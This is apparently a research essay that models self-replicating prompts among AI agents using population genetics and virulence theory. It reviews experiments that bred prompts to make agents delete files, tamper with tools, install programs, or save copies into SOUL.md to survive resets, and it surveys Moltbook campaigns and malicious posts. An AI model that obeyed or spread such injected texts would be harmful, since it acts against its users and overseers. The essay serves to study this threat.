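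The easiest quantity to follow is the odds, meaning the number of hosts with the better variant divided by the number without it. Every generation multiplies the odds by 1 + s. They start at 1 to 999, and the variant has all but taken over when they reach 999 to 1, so they have to grow by a factor of 999², or about a million. For any N, the number of generations, t, satisfies

(1 + s)^t = (N − 1)²

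When s is small, ln(1 + s) is close to s, which gives

t ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

With N = 1,000 and s = 0.1, selection needs about 138 generations, or 145 without the approximation. *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) gives the same formula for organisms with one copy of each gene.

The size of the population has little effect on the time needed. Going from a thousand hosts to a million only doubles the number of generations, from 138 to 276, and halving the advantage has the same effect. *Mutation, drift and selection in single-driver hematologic malignancy*, a study of a mutation linked to blood cancer, applies a version of the formula to about 15 billion bone marrow cells. With a 10 per cent advantage, the mutation would need roughly 450 cell divisions to spread through all of them, or five years at the study's assumed rate of 90 divisions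 a year. This version of the formula also allows for more than one carrier at the start. If ten of the 1,000 hosts began with the better prompt, the takeover would need 115 generations instead of 138.

Hardly anyone would notice the variant for much of this time. It needs about 47 generations to reach a tenth of the hosts, 44 to go from a tenth to nine tenths, and another 47 to replace the rest. Stephan estimates that favoured mutations in fruit flies likewise spend about 35 per cent of their takeover time at a share of a tenth or less.

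Adaptation usually takes more than one improvement. Ten improvements of this size would take almost 1,400 generations if each started only after the last had finished, but they can overlap. Stephan examines simulations of 20,000 individuals in which a mutation with an advantage of 0.2 appears while another, with an advantage of 0.1, is still spreading. If the two arise in separate individuals, one normally displaces the other unless sexual reproduction brings them together. When it did, the combination took over in fewer than 198 generations. This took only about 100 when the second mutation arose in an individual that already had the first. An agent that merges the best lines from two versions of a prompt does something similar to sexual reproduction, so selection can act on a new improvement to a prompt before the last one has finished spreading.

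### When chance decides

These calculations leave out luck. If the only host with a new variant loses it before infecting another host, the variant is gone, however persuasive it was. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains that a favoured mutation must first escape random loss while it is rare, and that a calculation based on averages describes it well only after that.

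Biologists call random changes in the shares of different variants drift. A standard formula, which the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived, gives the chance that a variant starting in one host eventually takes over:

(1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns))

| Hosts (N) | Advantage (s) | N × s | Chance of takeover | Chance with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 6% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 45% | 5% |
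| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 18% | 0.1% |

A 1 per cent advantage hardly matters among 20 hosts, but among 1,000 it makes a variant 20 times as likely to take over. For selection to outweigh chance, the number of hosts (N) times the advantage (s) has to be well above 1. Even then, most improvements fail. With 1,000 hosts and s = 0.1, more than four in five new variants disappear, so an improvement of this size would have to arise five or six times, on average, before one succeeded. The successful ones tend to have spread unusually fast at first by luck, which shortens the takeover. A formula in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* that takes chance into account gives about 118 generations for these takeovers instead of 138.

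Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026), in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*, explain how far biologists can rely on the product of population size (N) and selective advantage (s). A population of 100 with an advantage of 10 per cent behaves much like a population of 1,000 with an advantage of 1 per cent, but changes ten times as fast. This equivalence fails when s is large. It also doesn't hold for every result, since a single new variant is more likely to take over in the smaller population.

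A variant with no advantage can also take over a population of size N. The chance of this is 1 in N, and when it happens, it takes about 2N generations on average. In a population of 1,000, that is 2,000 generations, so selection probably helped a variant that took over in 138. In a population of 20, the average is only 40 generations, which makes drift much harder to rule out.

Resets affect N as well. Suppose infections have settled at a steady level, so that each infected host infects one other on average. If every session lasts equally long and meetings happen at random, the variance in the number of new hosts per infected host is 1. If resets also come at random moments, the variance is 2, because some hosts lose the text at once and others keep it for many meetings. Biologists divide N by this variance to get the effective population size. With random resets, 1,000 hosts would behave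 like 500, and the chance that a variant with s = 0.1 takes over would fall from 18 to about 9 per cent. If one host in five infected five others and the rest infected nobody, the variance would be 4, and 1,000 hosts would behave like 250.

### Hops and model releases

The time a takeover needs depends heavily on the length of a hop. These figures are for 1,000 hosts and use the simple formula:

| Advantage (s) | Generations | One hop an hour | One hop a day | One hop a week |
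|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69 | 3 days | 10 weeks | 16 months |
| 0.1 | 138 | 6 days | 4½ months | 2 years 8 months |
| 0.01 | 1,382 | 8 weeks | 3 years 9 months | 26 years |

*Persona Parasitology* estimates that companies update or replace the models that act as hosts on a timescale of months. If a model stays in use for six months, a prompt that makes one hop an hour has time for more than 30 successive takeovers at s = 0.1. A prompt that makes one hop a day has time for one. At one hop a week, a prompt gets 26 generations, so a variant could take over in time only if it infected about 70 per cent more hosts than its rivals.

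An advantage that large may not be possible. The action prompts in the virus chain already infected 55 per cent of the agents they met. With the same number of meetings, a variant that infected every agent would have an s of about 0.82, the maximum possible through persuasion alone. A variant could gain more only by making its host meet more agents or keep the text for longer.

The gains from selection can survive a change of model. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred most of their action prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5, and these usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash as well. But if the old wording spreads better on the new model, selection reverses. A variant that had reached half the hosts by gaining 10 per cent per generation for 69 generations would return to its starting share after about 69 generations of losing at the same rate. If the new model rejects the text, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, the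 lineage can continue only among agents that still run other models.

A prompt that spreads hourly between agents has plenty of time to adapt between model releases. One that spreads weekly through people's posts has very little, so the sceptical argument that there are too few generations for selection is strong in that case.

### What each copy has to preserve

All these figures assume that new copies inherit the advantage. If a fraction u of copies lose it at each hop and never get it back, the better variant's odds grow only if (1 + s)(1 − u) is above 1. With s = 0.1, u has to be below about 9 per cent.

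Staying below that limit isn't enough for a complete takeover, because the better variant keeps producing ordinary copies. Its share of the hosts settles at

((1 + s)(1 − u) − 1)/s

With s = 0.1 and a loss rate of 5 per cent, the better variant never exceeds 45 per cent of hosts. With a loss rate of 1 per cent, it levels off at 89 per cent. Even at that rate, a line of copies picked in advance would have only about a 25 per cent chance of keeping the advantage for 138 hops. Selection makes up for the losses because the branches that keep the advantage grow faster than the others.

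Only losses of the useful feature count towards u. If a prompt spreads well because it names the agent that recommended it, models can reword everything else without slowing its takeover.

An advantage that fades, like the hidden bias in the experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues, hinders selection more than one that occasionally disappears. Suppose a variant starts with s = 0.1, and the advantage shrinks by a tenth at every hop. The advantages then add up to no more than 1, so the variant's odds can grow by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, however many hops follow. A variant that started in one host out of 1,000 would end up in fewer than three. Such an influence could persist for a while, but it couldn't evolve by small steps, because each improvement would lose its advantage before selection could spread it.

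### Selection by survival alone

A stored prompt that never produces another copy can still outlast the prompts around it. Some philosophers and biologists count such survival as natural selection. Because this kind of selection doesn't require copying, it could act on prompts that spread too slowly for ordinary selection.

In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposed that biologists could assess fitness by how long some lineages persist compared with others. He had in mind clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems, for which counting offspring works badly. *The Epistemic Revolution Induced by Microbiome Studies* summarises his view that reproduction is only one way to persist, though a very common one. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has used a similar idea to defend the Gaia hypothesis that life on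 Earth keeps the planet habitable. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), he argues that the last common ancestor of all present life must have had competitors, and that its descendants as a whole outlasted those of its competitors, even though that whole never reproduced.

This kind of selection could quite easily occur in files. Suppose 500 agents have a plain note in their files, and another 500 have the same note with the heading "Required for audit". Nobody copies either version. Clean-up routines delete 10 per cent of the plain notes each day but only 5 per cent of the notes with the heading. After 30 days, about 21 plain notes and 107 with the heading remain, so the share with the heading has risen from 50 to over 80 per cent. After 100 days, about three notes remain, almost certainly all with the heading.

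Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that survival alone can make a protective trait more common but point out that it can't explain where the trait came from. Somebody had to write "Required for audit" before selection could favour it. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* reports a further objection, that without copying and mutation the variety in a population can only shrink. Agents that edit old notes could supply new variety, but differential survival would only remove the notes without protective features, and wouldn't give notes any tendency to acquire them, as *The evolution of Gaia(s)* argues about biospheres.

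Hermida and Okasha also insist that selection needs a population. If a researcher finds one old note with a protective heading, the heading may have saved it, or the note may have survived by chance. They compare this to tossing a biased coin once, getting heads, and asking whether the bias or chance was responsible. To show selection by survival among files, a researcher would need records of the deleted notes as well as the surviving ones.

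*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) distinguishes selection by survival from sequential selection, in which a single system keeps changing until it reaches a state that lasts. An example would be an agent that rewrites its SOUL.md after every session until it reaches wording it no longer changes. Hermida and Okasha deny that sequential selection is Darwinian, because it explains how one thing changed, not why a population contains some members rather than others. Long-lived files could therefore show a limited kind of selection, but prompts could build up new abilities to spread only if they were copied.

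### The 20-hop test

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for adaptation in their four action prompts by running a version of the virus chain with 20 hops and 20 meetings per hop. Between hops, they wiped the context as usual, but also emptied the memory file and deleted everything else except SOUL.md. Any inherited change therefore had to be in SOUL.md, where they could measure it.

Similarity to each original prompt was measured by counting how many of the six-word sequences in an infected agent's file also appeared in the original. The prompts to tamper with a programming tool and to delete files stayed almost the same. Changed versions soon died out, and most final copies were identical to the original. The prompt to install an unknown program changed mainly because agents kept only part of the text, after which its similarity stayed low but stable. The cryptocurrency advertisement split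 into two groups, one with almost none of the original wording and another that moved away from it gradually.

The researchers then sorted the files from the twentieth hop into strains, or groups of similar versions, and gave each strain 50 new meetings. Some changed strains of the advertisement and the installation prompt infected more agents than the originals did. The researchers left out the tool-tampering prompt because it had produced only one strain, which hardly differed from the original.

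Some of the successful changes made the text look more trustworthy. One version credited the instructions to a named agent and told the reader to trust them, and another listed everyone who had passed it on. Other changes made the text less pushy. An order to "execute immediately" became a suggestion to run the command if the program was missing. Some copies of the advertisement told the next agent that it could change or drop the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that this might have helped by encouraging further variation, though it would also have made copying less faithful.

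How large would an advantage have to be for a test of this size to reveal it? With N = 20, a takeover needs about 6/s generations, so a variant that appeared at the first hop could finish within 20 hops only if s was roughly 0.3 or more. Such a variant would infect about 72 per cent of partners instead of 55 per cent. If it appeared at the tenth hop, it would need about twice that advantage. (Only about 11 of the 20 agents caught a typical prompt at each hop, but dividing the meetings evenly reduced the role of chance, so treating the chain as a population of 20 is about right.)

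Drift alone could have changed the mix of strains a lot. If half the hosts held a variant with no advantage, its share would typically rise or fall by about 40 percentage points in 20 hops. A strain's presence at the end is therefore weak evidence that it had an advantage, which is why the separate comparison matters.

But 50 meetings per strain is also a small number. If two strains both infect 55 per cent of partners, their measured rates will often differ by 10 points, and only a gap of about 20 points, which corresponds to an s of about 0.36, would be hard to attribute to chance. Comparing many strains makes it more likely that the top score is due to chance. If ten strains all infected 55 per cent of partners, the best would still score about 66 per cent on average. The researchers would have needed about 1,260 meetings per strain to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage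 of 0.1. They conclude that selection can produce more infectious prompts even on this small scale, but the evidence is better described as suggestive, particularly as they report no statistical test of the differences.

A large network could select for improvements far too slight for this experiment to detect, provided that agents copied them accurately enough. Johri and colleagues explain a rule by which 20 hops among 20 hosts correspond to 1,000 hops among 1,000 hosts, and an advantage of 0.3 in the small population corresponds to 0.006 in the large one. At one hop an hour, 1,000 hops take six weeks.

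### Whether it was natural selection

The researchers decided who met whom, but this doesn't make the selection artificial. Biologists who grow bacteria in flasks also control where the bacteria live and how often they move to fresh food, yet differences in growth still determine which strains become common. Dividing new partners evenly among the infected agents removed some opportunities for selection, since a text couldn't spread more by making its host seek out more partners.

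The researchers had bred the prompts by artificial selection, scoring the candidates and having a language model rewrite the best ones. The 20-hop test had neither scores nor a designer, but a language model still judged which agents counted as infected. That judge might have eliminated any text that could spread without an explicit instruction to spread it.

Because the hosts write the changes, a prompt can improve without natural selection. Agents may rewrite it more persuasively as they pass it on, or the less persuasive versions may die out. Hermida and Okasha retell an example of this distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which every child in a school class is good at music. Perhaps each child had years of lessons, or perhaps the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. Only the exam resembles natural selection, because it changes which individuals are in the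 class rather than changing the individuals themselves.

Rewriting can make a version common even if it has no advantage at all. *Robust Estimation of Recent Effective Population Size from Number of Independent Origins* describes the spread of a mutation with an equation that has a separate term for each process:

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) + μ(1 − x)

x is the share of the population with the mutation, and μ is the rate at which others acquire it by mutating. Suppose agents soften a pushy instruction in 5 per cent of the copies that still contain it, so μ is 0.05. Without selection (s = 0), the softer version would reach half the hosts after 14 hops and 63 per cent after 20. The polite offers of help in the experiments by Stenzel and colleagues became common in much the same way.

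Researchers can separate the two effects if they know which copy came from which. The geneticist George Price published a general equation for this in 1970:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The left side is the change in the average of some trait z. The first term on the right is the change due to selection, which depends on whether copies with more of the trait leave more successors (w). The second term is the change that occurs between parent and offspring, such as when an agent rewrites the prompt.

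Suppose ten hosts hold a pushy version and ten hold a soft one. The pushy version infects eight new hosts and the soft one infects 12. If every copy is exact, the soft version's share rises from 50 per cent of the original hosts to 60 per cent of the new ones, entirely through selection. If agents also soften two of the eight pushy copies, the share reaches 70 per cent, and selection accounts for half of the rise.

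The virus chain records which agent infected which, so Papadopoulos and colleagues could make this calculation for every change they found. Without it, the most likely explanation for the more infectious strains is a combination of selection and the agents' own changes, which were far from random. Each infected agent got about the same number of partners, so any version that persuaded more of them would have left more successors. This selection was natural in the sense that nobody chose which versions spread, but that doesn't show that it caused most of the increase in infectiousness.

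## Traits that frequent resets would favour

Frequent resets may select among self-replicating prompts as well as limit them. If some prompts persist through resets better than others, they should become more common. Biologists have asked a similar question about parasites, which lose their hosts to death or recovery, and their answers suggest which traits to look for.

### Spreading before the host is lost

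When resets are frequent, a text that spreads slowly will lose many hosts before it can infect others. Suppose that resets come at random, once an hour on average, and that no file restores the text afterwards. One text makes its host write to other agents at once and infects five of them. Another takes three hours to gain the host's trust and then infects 15. Only about 5 per cent of hosts go three hours without a reset, so the slower text infects 0.75 new hosts on average and dies out. If resets came once a day on average, 88 per cent of hosts would last that long, and the slower text would infect about 13 new hosts on average, more than the faster one.

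Parasites also differ in how hard they exploit their hosts. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, explain the standard model, which splits the loss of hosts into three causes. In simplified notation, the reproduction number is

R = b/(m + a + g)

Here, b is the rate at which an infected host infects others while clean hosts are plentiful, m is the background death rate from other causes, and g is the recovery rate. The extra death rate that the parasite causes is a, which biologists call its virulence. A parasite that multiplies faster usually infects more hosts per day but also kills its host sooner, so b and a tend to rise together.

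For a prompt, m is the rate of ordinary resets that remove the text completely, a is the extra loss from people shutting agents down because of behaviour the text causes, and g is the rate at which agents drop the text during a session, for example when a summary omits it. Harm here means reducing the host's chances of continuing to run. A text that makes an agent delete a user's files therefore has a low a if nobody notices, while one that makes the agent talk constantly about whales might have a high a.

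Suppose a pushy text infects three agents an hour, but users shut its hosts down after an hour on average. A milder text infects only 0.6 agents an hour, but users tolerate it for a day. If agents never drop either text by themselves, the reproduction numbers are:

| Ordinary resets | Pushy text | Mild text |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Once a day | 2.9 | 7.2 |

With hourly resets, only the pushy text can last. The mild text gains little by keeping users happy, because a reset would soon end most of its sessions anyway. With daily resets, the mild text spreads better than the pushy text.

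The level of harm that maximises R depends on how b rises with a. If b grows with the square root of a, R is highest when a = m + g. If g is also zero, twice as many resets would favour twice as much harm. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* explains that if b instead rises in direct proportion to a, parasites evolve to be as harmful as possible. Nobody seems to have measured this curve for prompts. Even for parasites, Cressler and colleagues found surprisingly few experiments that demonstrate the trade-off, and few that measure the rates in the model.

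A closer parallel to resets comes from poultry farming. Rozins and Day (2016), in *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution*, modelled Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens. Farmers regularly empty a barn, clean it and bring in uninfected chicks, but virus left in the barn can infect the new flock. This resembles an operator who wipes every agent at once but misses some shared files. In the model, the winning strain is the one with the highest value of

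b/(a + ln(1/q)/T)

where T is the number of days between clearances and q is the number of infected birds at the start of a new flock divided by the number at the end of the old one. Clearing the barn therefore acts like an extra death rate spread over the whole period. Keeping flocks longer makes this rate smaller and favours milder strains.

Better cleaning favours harsher strains unless it removes the virus completely. With flocks that stay for 42 days, cutting q, the share of virus that survives cleaning, from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the extra rate from about 0.055 to 0.11 per day. If the same holds for agents, an operator who clears 99 per cent of infected files instead of 90 per cent will have fewer infections, but the remaining texts may become more forceful. This is only a model's prediction. Marek's disease has become much deadlier since the 1960s, but researchers have largely blamed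 vaccines that protect birds from illness without stopping them from spreading the virus.

### Survival outside the host

Some parasites can survive outside a host for a long time. The biologist Paul Ewald argued that these parasites lose less when their host dies, so they should evolve to be more harmful. Others named this idea the "curse of the pharaoh", after the death of Lord Carnarvon, who had entered the tomb of Tutankhamun.

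In 1996, Bonhoeffer, Lenski and Ebert tested the idea with a mathematical model of parasites that spread only through the environment. They found that once the number of infections had settled, survival outside the host did not affect the level of harm that was best for the parasite. Longer survival multiplies every strain's R by the same factor, so the same strain still has the highest R. Longer survival could favour more harm only while the number of infections was changing, as in a growing epidemic.

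Gandon found another exception in *The curse of the pharaoh hypothesis* (1998), which arises when several strains share a host. Parasites that survive longer outside are more likely to end up in a host with rivals, and a strain that exploits the host less then leaves more of it to them. In one version of the model, the favoured level of harm is 1 − r, where r measures how closely related the parasites within a host are. The favoured level is zero if they are all copies of one strain and rises as unrelated strains move in. Prompts could compete in a similar way for an agent's limited turns. A prompt that made the agent ignore all other requests might outcompete its rivals even if users then closed the session sooner.

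According to Cressler and colleagues, later models support Ewald's prediction in most scenarios, including when a parasite spreads both directly and through the environment. A prompt spreads in both ways if it travels in messages and also remains in shared documents.

The best-known evidence is *Pathogen survival in the external environment and the evolution of virulence* (Walther and Ewald, 2004), which compared 16 viruses and bacteria that infect the human respiratory tract. The smallpox virus killed about one in ten infected people and could survive outside the body for months. Rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold, caused no recorded deaths and usually survived only hours. Across all 16, the rank correlation between deadliness and survival outside the body was 0.86, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. The correlation also held for viruses and bacteria separately and after a correction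 for shared ancestry.

The figure is less reliable than it looks because ten of the 16 pathogens tied for last place in survival, so it depends heavily on the other six. It also depends on which deaths are counted. Bonhoeffer and colleagues had cited measles as a disease that is severe even though its virus doesn't last long outside the body. Walther and Ewald left out deaths from the bacterial infections that often follow measles, which reduced its death rate to about seven in 100,000 infections and made measles fit the pattern.

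However, Cressler and colleagues describe a comparison of 16 viruses that infect bacteria, in which the more harmful ones survived less well outside their hosts. *Variation in bacterial pathotype is consistent with the sit-and-wait hypothesis* (2024) mentions that a microbe may have to divide limited energy between survival and growth in the host, which could explain this result. Text on a disk uses no energy, so this trade-off wouldn't apply to prompts.

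It also matters whether a prompt's stored copy returns to the same agent or reaches others. A text in an agent's own SOUL.md survives ordinary resets, which lowers m. In the example above, this would be like moving from hourly to daily resets, which favours the mild text. Such a text also needs its agent to keep running, much as a parasite that passes from parent to offspring needs its host to live and breed. Cressler and colleagues report strong evidence, including from experiments, that parasites become milder when more of their spread is from parent to offspring. A text in a shared document, however, can infect readers long after the agent that wrote it has been shut down. Frequent resets might therefore favour milder texts in agents' own files and pushier texts in documents that reach new hosts.

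### Harm by route of transmission

*Persona Parasitology* makes similar predictions about spiral personas. If a persona depends on a long relationship with one user, it needs that user to keep coming back, so selection should make it fairly harmless or even helpful. A persona that spreads by getting people to post about it can do more harm, as long as they remain well enough to post. One that spreads through training data can do the most harm, because the user only has to upload the text. When AI systems pass a persona to each other, nothing selects against harm to humans, although the essay leaves open whether harm would then increase. It predicts that strains will specialise in different routes, making very mild and very harmful cases more common than moderate ones.

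Biology supports some of these predictions better than others. The essay compares people who post about a persona to vectors, animals such as mosquitoes that carry a parasite between hosts. Ewald predicted that parasites spread by vectors would be more harmful, but Cressler and colleagues report that mathematical models don't support this as a general rule and that the evidence is mixed. The prediction about long relationships is more plausible, because a persona that returns in the same user's next chat is a little like a parasite that passes from parent to offspring.

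A sick animal usually meets fewer others, but a user in visible distress may attract attention online, which could reverse the trade-off. *Persona Parasitology* acknowledges that causing a breakdown might help a persona spread.

### Texts bred with and without wipes

Papadopoulos and colleagues bred ideological texts in two settings, a virus chain and a coding project, which allows a rough test. Agents in the coding project, unlike those in the virus chain, kept their context throughout and could keep reminding one another of the message.

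When the researchers moved six texts from the coding project to the virus chain, the three about AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance lasted for ten hops. The whale text lasted only a few hops, and the texts about AI supremacy and German dominance infected no agents. Hosts of the three lasting texts wrote files that kept the chain going, but they showed little of the ideology when questioned, and usually less at later hops. Resets may not be the main reason the AI supremacy and German dominance texts failed, because they failed before any wipe. The researchers blame the standard SOUL.md, which the coding agents didn't have.

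The texts bred under wipes also contained different instructions. In the coding project, the texts about whales and AI welfare included instructions for each host to pass the message on in its own words. Under wipes, breeding often produced texts with instructions to copy at least part of the text exactly. The researchers compare these to quines, computer programs that print their own source code. Many of the new texts also listed files for the host to create, and some included a statement that it would soon lose its memory. The new whale text combined both approaches, with instructions for the host to save a fixed set of facts and add its own reasons for caring about them.

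This is roughly what we would expect if resets favour storage and accurate copying, but the contrast is weaker than it looks because breeding in the coding setting also rewarded storage. The coding text about AI supremacy already contained instructions for hosts to write its message into files and repeat a set phrase. Clean coding agents also knew that they might be shut down and that only their notes would remain, and the researchers judged infection from those notes.

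Neither setting tests whether resets favour more harmful texts. No user could close a session early, so a was effectively zero however badly a host behaved. However, agents often refused texts that seemed harmful, which lowered b. Unlike a cell exposed to a virus, a model can assess what a text would have it do before accepting it. Selection may therefore favour prompts that look harmless, whether or not they are.

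### What the writing model knew

The main objection is that selection may not have produced these traits. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the new versions. For the coding project, the researchers told it only to make a belief spread through a community of agents. For the virus chain, they described the set-up, including the wipes, to the model that wrote the first texts, and showed full transcripts to the model that revised them. The model could have asked for files and exact copies because it anticipated the resets.

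The scoring also rewarded storage directly. When breeding action prompts, the researchers gave a text 2 points if the new host saved it in SOUL.md and 1.5 if the host saved it in other files. Texts saved in SOUL.md therefore had a scoring advantage on top of any they gained by surviving the wipe.

Selection was also rather imprecise. The best three of the nine texts in each generation became parents. Each text's score came from the best of its three short chains, so a mediocre text could easily become a parent by luck. The more luck affected the choice of parents, the more any improvement must have come from the model's rewriting.

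Papadopoulos and colleagues examined part of this objection by looking at six themes that recurred in their texts. They asked Kimi K2.5 for ten new texts on each ideology and action, using the original instructions, then repeated this with instructions that didn't mention wipes or SOUL.md. Another model checked which themes appeared in these texts and in the successful texts that had been bred.

| Theme | New texts, wipes not mentioned | New texts, original instructions | Successful bred texts |
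|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes or mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness or persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as nodes to align | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

Most themes were about as common after selection as before it. Consciousness and persistence, which the researchers counted as one theme, appeared in 96 per cent of new texts under the original instructions, so selection could not have made it much more common. Mentioning the wipes seems to have mattered far more, since the figure was only 53 per cent when the instructions didn't mention them. Talk of a coming convergence changed the most after selection, falling from 50 to 14 per cent. Perhaps this theme put agents off, but the researchers didn't test that.

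The themes weren't peculiar to Kimi K2.5. When the researchers asked six models for such texts, five often used several of these themes. The exception was Llama 3.3, which mentioned consciousness or persistence in only 1 per cent of its texts. If Llama did the rewriting and that theme still became common under wipes, that would be much better evidence of selection.

A theme can be present from the start and still help a text spread. When the researchers removed the themes from harmful ideological texts, the texts usually spread less well, although the one about American dominance spread better. Removing the themes from action prompts made little difference overall. The researchers also bred new texts while telling the writing model to avoid the themes, including persistence, and some of these texts spread well. So a text can survive resets without dwelling on persistence, although the researchers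 could not remove every trace of the themes.

These comparisons don't settle whether selection favoured exact copying, because the researchers counted themes rather than requests for exact copies. They could count those requests in the same texts. A stronger test would use two settings that differed only in whether there were wipes, and a writing model that wasn't told which was which. It would also need a control group with randomly chosen parents. If exact copying became common only with both wipes and selection, the writing model's knowledge could not explain it.

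In the 20-hop test, where no separate model rewrote the texts, exact copies of two action prompts lasted longer than altered copies. Selection may therefore preserve exact copying in texts that already include an instruction to copy exactly. But all four prompts included that instruction from the start, so the test can't show that resets would produce the trait.

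## Evidence from agents and chatbots in public use

Researchers studying a public website usually have only similar posts with dates, whereas in a laboratory they know which agent infected which and when the software wiped each context. The posts form a lineage only if each agent copied the text from the one before. They may instead be similar because one person ran many accounts, or because a model writes the same kind of text whenever it starts afresh.

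One way to test whether a lineage can sustain itself is to see whether it continues after the original source stops posting. If an operator plants a text in 100 agents and each agent that carries it passes it to an average of 0.5 others (R = 0.5), about 100 more agents will eventually catch it, but the lineage will die out soon after the operator stops.

### Self-copying posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. After its first weekend, the Astral Codex Ten post *Moltbook* raised the question of whether one agent's good idea could spread and replicate among others. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who also built the simulated version of the network, studied this question in 1.4 million real posts dated up to 18 March.

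They first discarded about half the posts, which mentioned a token called mbc-20 that spammers were promoting. They searched the other 700,000 for phrases such as "repost this" and "modify your soul", which left about 35,000 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, written by only about 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a self-replicating prompt.

The researchers then looked for related posts that shared a link, an unusual name, a sequence of ten words or a similar meaning. In each of the several groups that at first looked like successful spread, one agent or a few had written most of the posts. With one partial exception, the others stopped soon after the main authors did.

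The most prominent campaign invited agents to describe daily life with their human on a Moltbook forum called m/askmoltys. Its posts also included instructions to add the full invitation to every future post and to save this rule in memory, so the text was well suited to surviving context resets. Seven accounts, which posted at the same regular pace and were probably controlled by one person, wrote the great majority of the posts. A few other agents followed the instructions, but the posts soon ended after the seven accounts stopped. The researchers found no sign that the agents who copied the invitation had spread it to others.

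Some of those few agents may have saved the rule and followed it again in later sessions, but the posts alone can't confirm this. Even if they did, the text would have persisted only in individual agents, without forming a lineage that could outlast them.

The partial exception was Crustafarianism, a mock religion based on crustaceans and moulting. One agent wrote most of its posts, but others kept posting briefly after that agent slowed down. Agents could join by running an installation command that overwrote their SOUL.md and memory with the religion's teachings, so the text could survive resets. But fewer than ten of the posts containing the command came from other agents, so new hosts rarely passed it on. Crustafarianism was also famous among people, some of whom may have told their agents to take part.

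This is fairly good evidence that no text with explicit copying instructions spread widely through Moltbook posts. It is weaker evidence about subtler texts, which the keyword search would have missed, and about comments, which the dataset did not include. Moltbook had about 17 comments per post in its first two weeks, according to figures in Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026).

### How much of the activity people drove

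Li tried to separate agents that acted alone from those that people were prompting. OpenClaw agents normally activate on a schedule, every four hours or more on Moltbook, so an agent acting without prompting should post fairly regularly. For each of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li classed authors with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a result above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the authors were autonomous and 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, with the rest in between.

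The first figure is probably too low, because an agent can wake up on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts at random on half of its wake-ups, it scores about 0.7 and falls in the unclear middle group. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of them. A long interruption can raise the score even more. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for a week, apart from one 48-hour gap, would score about 1.4 and count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the gap.

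A security breach took Moltbook offline at the end of January, and agents needed new login details before they could return. (Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.) Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular posting patterns, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This supports the idea that irregular accounts had people paying attention to them.

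Li also traced six themes that had attracted press attention, including machine consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None first appeared in a post by a clearly autonomous agent. All six made up a smaller share of posts after the shutdown. Hostility to humans fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent, and Crustafarianism from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent. Talk of secret languages fell least, from 0.75 to 0.48 per cent. Li concludes that most of these themes depended on people to keep them going.

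This is better evidence about where the themes came from than about how they lasted. A text that a person wrote can still start a lineage, as the bred prompts in the virus chain did. The shutdown cut agents off from the website but didn't erase their files, so it wasn't a context reset. Crustafarianism may have returned because agents still had it in SOUL.md, because they read old posts, or because their owners still enjoyed the joke. Each theme's share of posts also depends on what else agents were posting. Promotional posts rose from 20 to 28 per cent of the total, which alone would have slightly reduced the other themes' shares.

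The number of posts is a poor measure of how far a prompt has spread, because one operator can produce as much text as a successful lineage. Four accounts, which Li believes were working together, wrote about a third of the comments collected in the first period, almost all of them on 5 February. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs describes campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

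*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook barely adapted to one another and developed no shared points of reference that stabilised over time. A prompt that had taken over much of the platform should have produced some, but the study could have missed a small lineage of copied prompts.

Agents also return to some subjects without copying each other. 10a Labs sorted 4,943 heavily discussed posts by topic, and the largest group, 294 posts, was about memory and context management. Agents that keep losing their context have an obvious reason to write about it, so a post about surviving a reset needn't derive from an earlier one.

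### Agents that acted on strangers' posts

Agents in public use sometimes act on text from strangers. Zenity Labs, a security research group, published posts on Moltbook containing links to its own server, then mapped the internet addresses from which agents followed them. Some agents came back repeatedly. However, following a link doesn't pass the post on to anyone else.

Most attacks don't need their victims to pass anything on. 10a Labs classified about 1.5 per cent of 228,684 Moltbook posts as malicious, including attempts to steal login details and to get agents to run harmful commands. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that any post on Moltbook can reach any agent, so flooding the site may be easier than writing a prompt that copies itself.

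Self-copying would be more useful inside a company, where an attacker might have to go through several agents to reach one with special permissions. Outside researchers can't normally see those agents' conversations. The lack of a lineage on Moltbook is therefore weaker evidence about private networks.

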